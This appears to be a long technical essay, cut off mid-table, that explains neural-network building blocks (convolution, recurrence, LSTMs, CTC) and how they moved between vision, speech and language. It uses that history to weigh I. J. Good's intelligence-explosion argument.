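# One family of neural networks for vision, speech and language, and the argument that this points to an intelligence explosion

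## Architectures, weights, and what it means for one design to serve many tasks

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It passes data through layers of simple arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs are right. Between about 2012 and 2018, such networks became the main method in image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation, fields that had previously shared few methods. Researchers adapted the networks from one field to the next with fairly small design changes. Some writers argued that because one family of networks can learn many different tasks after small changes, an intelligence explosion is more likely than it would otherwise seem. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI that improves AI.

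Whether the argument's first step is true depends on what counts as one family and what counts as a small change. Judging either requires some knowledge of what goes into a network.

### Layers, weights and training

Take a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels high and 28 wide. To a computer it is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A layer turns this list into a new list. Each entry of the new list comes from a unit, which multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In symbols, unit *j* computes

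$$y_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

where the *x* are the inputs, the *w* the weights and *b* the bias. The most popular choice of *f* in the mid-2010s, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) in their review *Deep learning*, was the rectified linear unit, which simply replaces a negative total with zero. Without some such function there would be no point in stacking layers, because a chain of weighted sums collapses into a single weighted sum.

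A layer is "fully connected" when every unit receives every input. A fully connected layer of 100 units on this image has 784 × 100 = 78,400 connection weights and 100 biases. Biases are usually counted as weights too, which brings the total to 78,500. In his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen does the same calculation for 30 units and gets 23,550. A last layer of ten units, one per digit, can then turn the 100 outputs into ten scores.

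At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training needs a measure of how wrong they are, the loss. For a task like this one, the scores first become probabilities, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

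$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the last layer back to the first. LeCun and colleagues describe it as just a practical application of the chain rule for derivatives. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and the steps repeat until the average loss stops falling. Researchers then measure performance on a test set of examples kept out of training, because a network that had only memorized its training images would be useless.

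### What people design and what training finds

People write the architecture, which specifies the operations the network applies, their order and their size. The digit network has two fully connected layers, the first with 100 units and the second with ten, and a rectified linear unit between them. A few lines of code are enough to specify this. Training finds the rest, which is 79,510 numbers in this small example and, according to LeCun and colleagues, often hundreds of millions in the systems of 2015. Much of the appeal of the two-step claim comes from this difference in size, because a human contribution this short may also be easy to improve.

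People choose more than the architecture, however. They also choose the learning rate, the loss, the training data, how to encode the inputs and when to stop training, none of which appears in a diagram of the network. At the height of this period, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues at Google wrote in *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017) that getting a deep network to work well on any given problem took research into the architecture and then a long period of tuning.

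Training also requires compute, the amount of calculation measured in arithmetic operations. The 100-unit layer performs 78,400 multiplications and about as many additions for each image. Training multiplies this by two or three for the backward sweep, then by the number of images and the number of passes through them. Better hardware or a bigger budget can therefore improve a network without changing its architecture, so when results improve, it is hard to tell how much the design contributed.

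An architecture matters mostly through its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions it makes about the data before training. Every learning method has to assume something. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and a method that fits a straight line has chosen a shape in advance. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. According to the paper, a strong bias reduces flexibility but often reduces the number of examples needed, while a bias that doesn't match the data makes results worse.

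By their account, the fully connected layer has a very weak bias, since any input can interact with any other. If the pixels of every image were shuffled by the same fixed rule, people could no longer read the digits, but a fully connected network would learn them just as well as before, because nothing in its design marks two pixels as neighbours. The weak bias does little harm on an easy task like this one, and Nielsen's fully connected networks classify more than 98 percent of the test digits correctly. It does much more harm on photographs, where there are far more inputs.

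Three other operations build in more or different structure, and nearly all the networks discussed here combine them. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or sequence, on the assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere. Recurrence processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. Attention lets each position use information from any other, weighted by relevance, which the network computes for each input. The transformer, introduced in 2017, consists mainly of attention layers.

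A fully connected layer with the right weights could do the work of a convolution. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) grants this in its discussion of inductive bias, but adds that training is very unlikely to find those weights unless the design enforces them. So a network that can represent a solution won't necessarily learn it, and the choice of architecture affects whether it does.

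### Before the takeover

For decades, the hard part was building the feature extractor, a hand-written stage that turned raw data into a form a simple learning method could handle. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog. Two photographs of a Samoyed may have almost no pixel values in common if the poses and backgrounds differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may match closely. A simple classifier that works on raw pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf, so people had to work out by hand which properties of an image stay the same when the pose changes.

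Vision, speech and translation each had their own methods, and an expert in one field's methods had little to contribute to the other two. In vision, engineers designed descriptors such as SIFT, which summarizes the pattern of edges around distinctive points in an image. Speech researchers computed features modelled on human hearing and combined them with pronunciation dictionaries and statistical models of how one sound follows another. Translation groups built tables of matching phrases, and some added grammatical parsers.

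Deep learning replaced much of this work with layers that learn their features during training. LeCun and two colleagues, all pioneers of the method, were therefore confident in 2015 that it would keep succeeding, because it needed very little engineering by hand and so could benefit directly from more data and computation. Kaiser and colleagues' remark about tuning, two years later, qualifies this. Hand-work had shrunk and shifted from the features to the architecture and training settings.

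### Three meanings of "the same architecture"

People who say the same architecture handles vision, speech and language may mean any of three things, and the weakest is much easier to establish than the strongest.

Two networks can share a building block, such as the convolutional layer, but differ in depth, size and the rest of their design. This was the usual situation in the mid-2010s. Kaiser and colleagues describe convolutional networks as the tool for vision and recurrent networks as the tool for language, with each network designed and tuned for its own problem.

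In a shared design, the architecture stays the same from task to task, except for the stages where data enters and answers leave, and the network is trained from scratch each time. Transformers came close to this. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe their spread from machine translation to vision and other domains as a wave of "unification". Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), had already listed transformer-based methods for text, images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules, but they called these methods only "similar", which leaves room for a fair amount of adjustment.

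With shared weights, one trained network performs all the tasks using the same set of numbers. Kaiser and colleagues built an early example that learned eight tasks at once, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. It still used small separate sub-networks to convert each kind of data, and its results fell short of the best specialized systems.

Some common practices fall between sharing a design and sharing weights. *Computer Audition* (2024), an overview of machine listening, describes how many projects took a standard architecture already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adjusted its weights for a new task. The networks therefore started with the same weights but ended up with different ones. Bommasani and colleagues see a steady trend toward more sharing over time. In their account, applications first shared a learning algorithm,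 then an architecture, and from the end of 2018, at least in language processing, the trained model itself.

"Many tasks" can cover two kinds of change, which Rohlfs (2022) separates in *Generalization in neural networks*. In a change of task, the input format stays much the same and the questions change, while in a change of modality, the data take a different form, as when a method for images is applied to sound. Sorting photographs by breed of dog and then by make of car is a change of task, and would be weaker evidence of generality than a change from photographs to speech.

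The shared design is probably the meaning that matters most for the inference to an explosion, because an improvement to it would help every task that uses it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of a long debate about rapid self-improvement, observes that a real improvement to how transformers work would help speech recognition, language modelling and image recognition together. A shared building block supports the inference much less, because people would still have to rework each network around the better block. Designers also still choose a network to suit the data when the data are unusual. Yidi Qi, in a tutorial in Howard, Qi and Silva's *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), advises mathematicians to match the inductive bias to the structure of their objects instead of defaulting to the largest model, and uses different kinds of network for number sequences, graphs and differential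 equations.

### How researchers score the tasks

Each field has its own yardstick, and four of them come up again and again.

Top-5 accuracy is used in image classification, especially in the ImageNet contest, which has 1,000 categories. The network ranks the categories, and its answer counts as correct if the true label is among the first five. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a network given a photograph of a Samoyed ranks Samoyed first, followed by papillon, Pomeranian, Arctic fox and Eskimo dog. The same list would also have counted as correct if the animal had been an Arctic fox. The measure is deliberately lenient because many photographs contain more than one thing that a label could describe.

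Word error rate belongs to speech recognition. It compares the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong, missing and extra words:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

If a speaker says "turn the kitchen light off" and the transcript reads "turn a kitchen light", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in five words, a word error rate of 40 percent. Extra words also count as errors, so a very bad transcript can have a rate above 100 percent.

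BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with human translations. It computes the share of the machine's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human version, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores usually run from 0 to 100. A good translation in unexpected words scores badly, and scores on different test sets can't be compared. The best results that Kaiser and colleagues quote from 2017 are 26.0 for English to German and 40.5 for English to French, but this doesn't mean that the French system was 50% better.

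Perplexity applies to language models, networks that predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the flavour of the task with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond being so beautifully something, where "blue" or "clear" is a likely ending and "refrigerator" is not. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, with the same logarithmic loss as in the digit example:

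$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{word}_i \mid \text{earlier words})\Big)$$

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely words. Many models predict fragments of words instead, so their perplexities are not directly comparable with those of models that predict whole words.

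Lower is better for word error rate and perplexity, and higher is better for the other two measures. Scores on one measure can't be converted into scores on another, so saying that one design "works" on several tasks can only mean that it does well against each field's specialized systems, by that field's own measure.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The second step of the claim goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

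Good's definition starts with a machine that already outdoes every human at everything, and it doesn't specify how fast the intelligence explosion would happen. Later writers have relaxed the starting condition, because AI might speed up AI research well before it surpasses people in all respects. Some have also added a timetable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took one side in the debate over "FOOM", had in mind a local jump in capability within weeks or hours. Good also didn't specify how the machine would improve. It might design a successor or improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", so his idea included better hardware from the beginning.

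Surprisingly, Good's essay, first drafted in 1963, already contains much of the argument's first step. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought that its builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely take care of that if they chose its parameters correctly. He expected them to choose the parameters, and even the design philosophy, through speculation, theory and experiment, by successive approximation. People did that work in the years after 2012. The success of one family of networks at many tasks does not by itself settle whether machines can take over that work, or whether each improvement would then make the next one easier to find.

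## Convolution in images, sound and text

Between 1989 and 2017, researchers used convolution to tell consonants apart, label photographs, judge the sentiment of film reviews, generate speech and translate text. They kept the same operation but changed the shape of the kernel and how it moves over the data. These changes are specific enough to list, so we can use convolution to check how small the "small changes" between tasks were.

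### A few weights, applied everywhere

A convolutional layer has a kernel (or filter), a short list of weights that it applies at every position of the input. For a sequence *x* and a kernel of width *k*, the output at position *i* is

$$y_i = f\Big(b + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} w_l\,x_{i+l}\Big)$$

This is the formula for an ordinary unit, except that the weights are the same for every *i*. For example, applying the kernel (−1, 1), with no bias, to the sequence 2, 2, 2, 7, 7 gives the weighted sums 0, 0, 5, 0. The 5 marks the jump from 2 to 7. If the jump comes one step later, so does the 5. In a real network, training would find the two weights.

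For an image, the kernel is a small rectangle that moves in two directions:

$$y_{i,j} = f\Big(b + \sum_{l}\sum_{m} w_{l,m}\,x_{i+l,\,j+m}\Big)$$

A 5 by 5 kernel has 25 weights and a bias, and it fits into the 28 by 28 digit at 24 × 24 positions. Nielsen's *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses 20 such kernels, each of which can learn a different pattern, for a total of 520 weights and biases. The fully connected layer of 100 units needs 78,500, about 150 times as many. If anything, this understates the saving, because the 20 kernels produce 11,520 outputs, and a fully connected layer with that many outputs would need about nine million weights. The kernels still perform 288,000 multiplications per image, more than three times as many as the 100-unit layer, so sharing weights mainly reduces the number of values that training has to find. The design rule in *Handwritten Digit Recognition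 with a Back-Propagation Network*, an early paper on convolutional networks, was to minimize that number without overly reducing what the network can compute, because this makes the network more likely to do well on new examples.

A designer also chooses several other settings. The stride is how far the kernel moves at each step. Padding adds zeros at the edges, usually to keep the output as long as the input. Pooling condenses the output, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which shrinks 24 × 24 outputs to 12 × 12 and discards exact positions. Dilation spreads the kernel's weights apart, so it skips the inputs in between. When each position holds several numbers, called channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel, the kernel covers all of them at once. Designers can adapt a kernel to a new kind of data partly by deciding what to treat as a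 position and what as a channel.

### From consonants to photographs

One of the first convolutional networks trained by backpropagation was for speech. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues built it to distinguish the consonants B, D and G in recordings of Japanese words (*Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, 1989). Its input was 15 frames of sound, one every 10 milliseconds, each giving the energy in 16 frequency bands. The first layer had eight kernels, each covering three frames and all 16 bands, so each had 48 weights. Three more kernels, one per consonant, covered five frames of the first layer's output, and the last stage added up each consonant's score over time. During training, the team averaged the weight changes from all positions and applied the average to every copy of a kernel, which kept the copies identical.

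The frequency bands act as channels here, so the kernels slide only along time. This suits speech, since a D that comes 20 milliseconds late is still a D, while a change in its frequencies may make it a different sound. The network recognized the syllable "do" even when it was shifted 30 milliseconds earlier or later. On 1,946 test sounds from three speakers, with a separate network for each speaker, the networks were right 98.5 percent of the time, against 93.7 percent for the best of the group's hidden Markov models, the standard statistical method of the day. The experiment covered only three consonants, and Waibel and colleagues caution that it can't separate the effect of the recognizer from that of the encoding, because each method received the sound in an encoding chosen to suit it.

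The step from speech to images happened partly because researchers changed fields. Léon Bottou, who made time-delay networks efficient enough for an ordinary workstation, recalls that this work led to a long collaboration with Yann LeCun on image recognition. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio (1995) treat the time-delay network as a convolutional network that shares its weights along one dimension, instead of the two used for images. Their example, a character recognizer, alternates 5 by 5 kernels with layers that average over 2 by 2 squares. It still needed characters of roughly standard size and orientation, and LeCun and Bengio thought that a fully neural image or speech recognizer would require "radically new architectural ideas".

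For images, this proved too pessimistic. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories and reached a top-5 error of 18.9 percent, which they later lowered to 17.0. Their network, now known as AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, describes what had changed since LeNet, LeCun's digit network. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, while LeNet has five. Its first kernel is 11 by 11 and moves four pixels at a time, to handle images eight times as wide, and the later kernels are 5 by 5 and then 3 by 3. Max-pooling and rectified linear units replaced older versions of the same steps, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced memorization. Most of these changes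 are to sizes and settings. AlexNet also had far more labelled images than its predecessors and a fast implementation on graphics processors, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

### Image networks applied to sound

AlexNet and LeNet both process images. A more direct test of generality is to take networks that their designers had refined on photographs and train them on something else. Hershey, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) did this at Google in *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification*, using the soundtracks of 70 million YouTube videos (5.24 million hours). The networks had to predict each video's topic labels, such as "Trumpet" or "Boeing 757", from its sound alone.

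The team first cut each soundtrack into pieces of 960 milliseconds and measured the energy in 64 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. This turned each piece into a spectrogram, a picture-like grid of 96 by 64 numbers with time along one side and frequency along the other. They gave each piece all the labels of its video, even if nothing relevant was audible in it. To classify a whole video, they averaged the scores of its pieces.

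They then trained four well-known image networks from scratch on these grids, using the 3,087 most frequent labels. Each network got a new last layer that gives every label its own yes-or-no score, because a video can have several labels. They made few other changes, and the table lists the main ones. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random video with a given label above a random video without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how near the top of a ranked list the correct videos come. It is low throughout because most labels are rare.

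| Network | Main changes for sound | Weights, image → sound | Multiplications, image → sound | AUC | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (baseline built for the test) | 11.2 million | 11.2 million | 0.851 | 0.058 |
| AlexNet | first stride cut from 4 to 2 × 1 | 62.4 → 37.3 million | 1.1 billion → 767 million | 0.894 | 0.115 |
| VGG | kernels and strides unchanged | 144 → 62 million | 20 → 2.4 billion | 0.911 | 0.161 |
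| Inception V3 | first four layers and a side branch removed; last pooling 10 × 6 | 27 → 28 million | 5.6 → 4.7 billion | 0.918 | 0.181 |
| ResNet-50 | stride of 2 removed from first layer; last pooling 6 × 4 | 26 → 30 million | 3.8 → 1.9 billion | 0.916 | 0.182 |

Nearly all the changes compensate for the input grids being much smaller than photographs. A network that shrank them as fast as it shrinks photographs would leave little data for its later layers. VGG also has less than half as many weights as before, because a smaller grid leaves fewer outputs to connect to the first fully connected layer.

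All four convolutional networks beat the baseline. They also did far more arithmetic, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The group tried baselines with up to six layers and 4,000 units per layer, and the best had only three layers of 1,000 units, although no baseline did nearly as much arithmetic as the convolutional networks. ResNet-50 also beat VGG while using fewer multiplications.

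The ranking of the networks matters more to the argument for an intelligence explosion than their margin over the baseline. AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG from 2014 and the other two from 2015. The newer networks also did better on sound, although their designers had improved them for photographs. In this case, an improvement made for one modality carried over to another with almost no further design work, and the argument depends on a shared design making such transfer possible.

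There are reasons for caution. The experiment included no specialized system for sound, though Hershey and colleagues mention that another group had just won a 2016 contest in recognizing acoustic scenes with a VGG classifier on spectrograms. An automatic system generated the labels from titles, descriptions and even the pictures, and some labels, such as "Web Page", have little to do with sound. People also designed the spectrogram, spacing its frequency bands to suit human hearing, so they did part of the adaptation before the data reached the network. The team also searched for suitable learning rates and numbers of processors for each architecture, work that a list of design changes leaves out.

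More training data also helped, up to a point. ResNet-50 reached an mAP of 0.118 with 23,000 training videos, 0.162 with 70,000 and 0.203 with 700,000. With 70 million it reached only 0.206, but training stopped before it had gone through all of them once. On Audio Set, a smaller collection of ten-second clips with labelled sounds, a simple classifier scored 0.314 using features from the trained ResNet-50, compared with 0.137 using spectrograms.

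Other groups found much the same. *Reducing Model Complexity for DNN Based Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2017) reports that convolutional networks did better than fully connected and recurrent ones on part of Audio Set. *An Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks for Audio Classification* (2020) started from five networks already trained on photographs.

### Sentences as strips of vectors

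Text has no obvious counterpart to brightness or loudness, so networks usually represent each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. A sentence then becomes a sequence of vectors, one per word.

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, put a single convolutional layer on top of such strips. The kernels slide along the sentence, covering three, four or five words at a time, with all 300 numbers of each word as channels. There are 100 kernels of each width, for a total of 360,000 weights. Each kernel might respond to a certain kind of phrase, and the network keeps only its strongest response in the sentence. This pooling turns a sentence of any length into 300 numbers, one per kernel, which a last layer converts into class probabilities. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional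 Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, handled varying length with a pooling step that keeps several of the strongest responses and adjusts their number to the sentence.

Kim's networks beat the best published results on four of seven tasks, using the same settings for all seven. Much of the improvement came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. The network classified 76.1 percent of film-review sentences correctly when it started with random vectors, and 81.0 percent when it used the pretrained ones, even when training did not change them. On sorting questions by type, Kim's best network scored 93.6 percent, below the 95.0 percent of an older method that used 60 hand-coded rules.

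Kim also reports that networks with essentially the same design can perform differently. On a five-way sentiment task, an earlier network by Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom scored 37.4 percent, while Kim's scored 45.0 without the ready-made vectors. Kim attributes the difference to the newer network having more kernels, in several widths.

This is a shared building block rather than a shared design. *Character-level Convolutional Network for Text Classification Applied to Chinese Corpus* (2016) contrasts Kim's one convolutional layer with image networks of up to 152 layers. Text networks did grow to 29 layers and beyond, but nobody could adapt ResNet to sentences with as few changes as Hershey's group made for sound.

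### Reaching further back with dilation

A network can pool away most of the detail when it classifies a sentence or a clip, but not when it generates sound, because the output must have as many steps as the recording, at least 16,000 per second. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that predicts each value of a sound wave from the values before it. The network is adapted from PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel. Its kernels run along time instead of across a picture. It shifts each layer's output so that no prediction can depend on later values, which makes the convolution "causal" (PixelCNN does this by setting some kernel weights to zero). It also uses dilation to draw on values from further back in time.

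The reach of a stack of convolutional layers, also called its receptive field, is the number of input steps that can influence one output. With kernel width *k*, stride 1 and dilation *d* in each layer, it is

$$R = 1 + (k-1)\sum_{\text{layers}} d$$

Ten ordinary layers of width 2 have a reach of 11 steps. If the dilations double from layer to layer, from 1 to 512, they sum to 1,023 and the reach grows to 1,024 steps with the same number of weights. The first layer combines neighbouring values, the second combines results two steps apart, the third four steps apart, and so on. No input within the span is skipped. Without dilation, this reach would take 1,023 layers. At 16,000 values a second, 1,024 steps are 64 milliseconds of sound, which is shorter than many syllables. WaveNet therefore repeats the block of ten layers, and each repetition adds 1,023 steps to the reach.

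Listeners rated its English speech 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best earlier system and 4.55 for recordings of a person. A separate program converted the text into linguistic features for the network. To test it on speech recognition, the team added a pooling layer that averaged over 10 milliseconds and a few convolutions that could also use later sound. The adapted network got 18.8 percent of phonemes wrong on a standard set of recordings, which was to the team's knowledge the best result then for a model trained directly on sound waves.

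Members of the same laboratory, DeepMind, applied the idea to text within weeks. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) describes ByteNet, which translates character by character. One stack of 30 convolutional blocks processes the source sentence, and a second stack on top of it generates the translation. The kernels have width 3, and the dilations rise from 1 to 16 six times, giving a reach of more than 300 characters. Only the second stack needs causal convolution, because the whole source sentence is available from the start. ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU on English-to-German translation. Trained alone to predict Wikipedia text, the second stack achieved 1.31 bits per character, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.5 equally likely characters.

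Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, got better translations without dilation. Their network stacks kernels of width 3, mostly 13 to 20 layers deep, and works on fragments of words, so a short reach covers more text than it would with single characters. Padding and trimming keep future words out of the half that writes the translation. Since a convolution gives the same response wherever a pattern occurs, they added a vector for each position to the word vectors, though removing the position vectors lowered the score by only 0.5 BLEU. The network scored 25.16 BLEU from English to German and 40.51 from English to French, slightly ahead of Google's recurrent system, and translated about nine times as fast on older hardware.

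However, this success depended on attention as well as convolution. Every layer in the half of the network that wrote the translation had an attention step that could draw on any word of the source sentence. In a smaller version of the network, keeping attention only in the last layer reduced the score from 21.63 to 20.24. The convolutions processed nearby words, and attention matched words between the two languages. Training the French system took eight graphics processors about 37 days.

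### Where convolution breaks

None of these scores is still a record. Transformers now lead in translation and text classification. In image classification, speech and general sound recognition, the leading models are mostly transformers or hybrids, and some of these keep convolutional layers for local detail.

Convolution's main weakness is in connecting inputs that are far apart. WaveNet's speech model could use only the previous 240 milliseconds of audio, and when given only linguistic features, it sometimes stressed the wrong word in a sentence. Van den Oord and colleagues think this reach was too short to capture intonation, and the problem went away once a separate model, working at a much coarser time scale, supplied the pitch. Without any text, the network produced smooth, human-sounding babble because it could take into account only the last two or three speech sounds. In music,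 the genre, instruments and volume still drifted from one second to the next, even with a reach of several seconds. A long reach allows distant inputs to influence the output, but the network still has to learn to use them.

A kernel also applies its weights at fixed offsets, but the word that determines what "it" means may be four words back in one sentence and fourteen in another. A convolutional network needs kernels and layers that cover all these distances, while attention can compute which word matters from the words themselves. Pooling in Kim's network keeps whether a phrase occurred but discards where, so two sentences with the same short phrases in a different order give its last layer nearly the same input.

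Convolution's other weakness is data in which neighbouring values have no special relationship. LeCun and Bengio justify local kernels by the fact that nearby pixels, or nearby moments of a recording, are highly correlated. In a table of hospital records, the age column may be next to blood pressure or postcode, and the order means nothing. A kernel covering three adjacent columns would combine values that are together only by chance, and there is no reason a pattern in columns two to four should mean the same thing in columns seven to nine. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would do similar damage to a convolutional network, though it leaves a fully connected one unharmed.

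Spectrograms lie somewhere in between. Hershey and colleagues acknowledge that time and frequency represent different things, which might be a reason to use an architecture specific to sound. Using a square kernel means assuming that a pattern has the same meaning after a shift in pitch as after a shift in time, an assumption Waibel's group avoided in 1989. The image networks still did well when trained on millions of hours of sound, so a design can evidently work despite some mismatch with its data if there is enough data.

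## Recurrence in speech, translation and captions

A convolutional network can only use inputs within a range that its designers fix in advance. A recurrent network has no such limit in principle, because it maintains a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the inputs so far. By the mid-2010s, recurrent networks were the default choice for almost any task involving sequences, and a few standard designs were used for speech recognition, translation, image captioning and grammatical analysis.

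### Why early inputs fade

The simplest recurrent layer computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where *x* is the input at step *t*, *h* is the hidden state, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights *W*, *U* and *b* are the same at every step, so the layer can process five words or five thousand without needing more of them.

Feeding the state back into itself causes trouble over long spans. Suppose the state is a single number, *U* is 0.9, and we ignore the tanh. An input that adds 1 to the state contributes 0.9 one step later, 0.81 after two steps and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, after 100 steps. If *U* is 1.1 instead, the contribution grows to about 13,800. Training runs into the same product. With the tanh included, the effect of the starting state on the state at step *t* is

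$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_0} = \prod_{s=1}^{t} U\,(1-h_s^2)$$

and since the term in brackets is never above 1, the tanh can only make the fading worse. When the product is close to zero, gradient descent gets almost no signal that an early input mattered, so it can't learn to preserve that input. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed both problems, known as vanishing and exploding gradients. Explosion has an easy remedy, which is to shrink any training step that exceeds a set length. Researchers mostly dealt with vanishing by changing the architecture.

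### The LSTM, gate by gate

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second list of numbers, the cell state *c*. Three gates control it. Each gate is a small layer whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, because it uses the logistic function σ instead of tanh:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
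o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The forget gate *f* sets how much of each old cell value to keep, the input gate *i* sets how much new content to add, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell to pass to the rest of the network.

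A cell might store whether the subject of a sentence is plural. When the word "keys" arrives, the input gate opens and the cell takes the value 1. If the forget gate then stays at 0.999, the cell still holds 0.90 after 100 steps, compared with 0.00003 in the simple network. At the end of the sentence, the forget gate can drop to zero and clear the cell. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) attributes the LSTM's long memory to the cell's link to itself, which has a weight near 1 and carries both signals and gradients over long spans.

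To test which parts of an LSTM are necessary, Greff and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time, on speech, handwriting and music. *LSTM* (2015) reports that removing the forget gate or the final tanh made results significantly worse on all three. Removing the input or output gate made them significantly worse only on speech and handwriting. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular simplification from 2014, works with two gates and no separate cell.

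Researchers also used automated search to look for better recurrent designs. In 2015, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever tried more than ten thousand and concluded that if any designs much better than the LSTM existed, they were "not trivial to find". This is early evidence against the idea that machines can easily improve a general architecture. But the search covered only recurrent networks, so it could not have found the transformer, a non-recurrent design that overtook the LSTM two years later.

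### Speech without an alignment

A ten-second recording may contain a thousand frames of sound and only 140 letters. Training a network frame by frame requires knowing which letter belongs to which frame, and older systems got these alignments from another statistical model, which made errors. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss function from 2006, lets a network train without them.

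At every step the network gives a probability to each letter and to an extra symbol, the blank, which means "no letter here". A rule turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. (A double letter therefore needs a blank in the middle.) With three steps and the target "to", five sequences give the right text: t-t-o, t-o-o, t-o-blank, t-blank-o and blank-t-o. CTC adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the sum:

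$$L = -\ln \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{alignments}}\ \prod_{t} p_t(a_t)$$

If the five sequences have probabilities of 0.168, 0.168, 0.048, 0.224 and 0.021, the total is 0.629 and the loss is 0.46. Real recordings have too many alignments to list, but an efficient algorithm can compute the sum step by step. CTC changes only what happens at the output, so the recurrent layers below can stay unchanged.

Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with CTC to recognize phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in a standard collection of recordings called TIMIT. Most of their networks were bidirectional, with one set of layers running forwards through the recording and another running backwards. A network of three simple tanh layers got 37.6 percent of phonemes wrong. With about the same number of weights, three LSTM layers got 18.6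 percent wrong and a single wide LSTM layer got 23.0 percent wrong. The best result, a record at the time, was 17.7 percent, from a version with a second network that predicted each phoneme from the previous ones. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between tanh and LSTM is far too large for that.

Two years later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a much bigger system built at Baidu on the same principle, with one design for English and Mandarin. Convolutional layers process a spectrogram and shorten it, recurrent layers run over the result in both directions, and a last layer gives the probabilities of written characters for CTC. The best English network had three convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and 100 million weights. The system used no pronunciation dictionary, but a separate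 statistical model of which words tend to follow one another helped choose the final text.

For Mandarin, the team trained new weights and changed the parts of the system that depend on how the language is written:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
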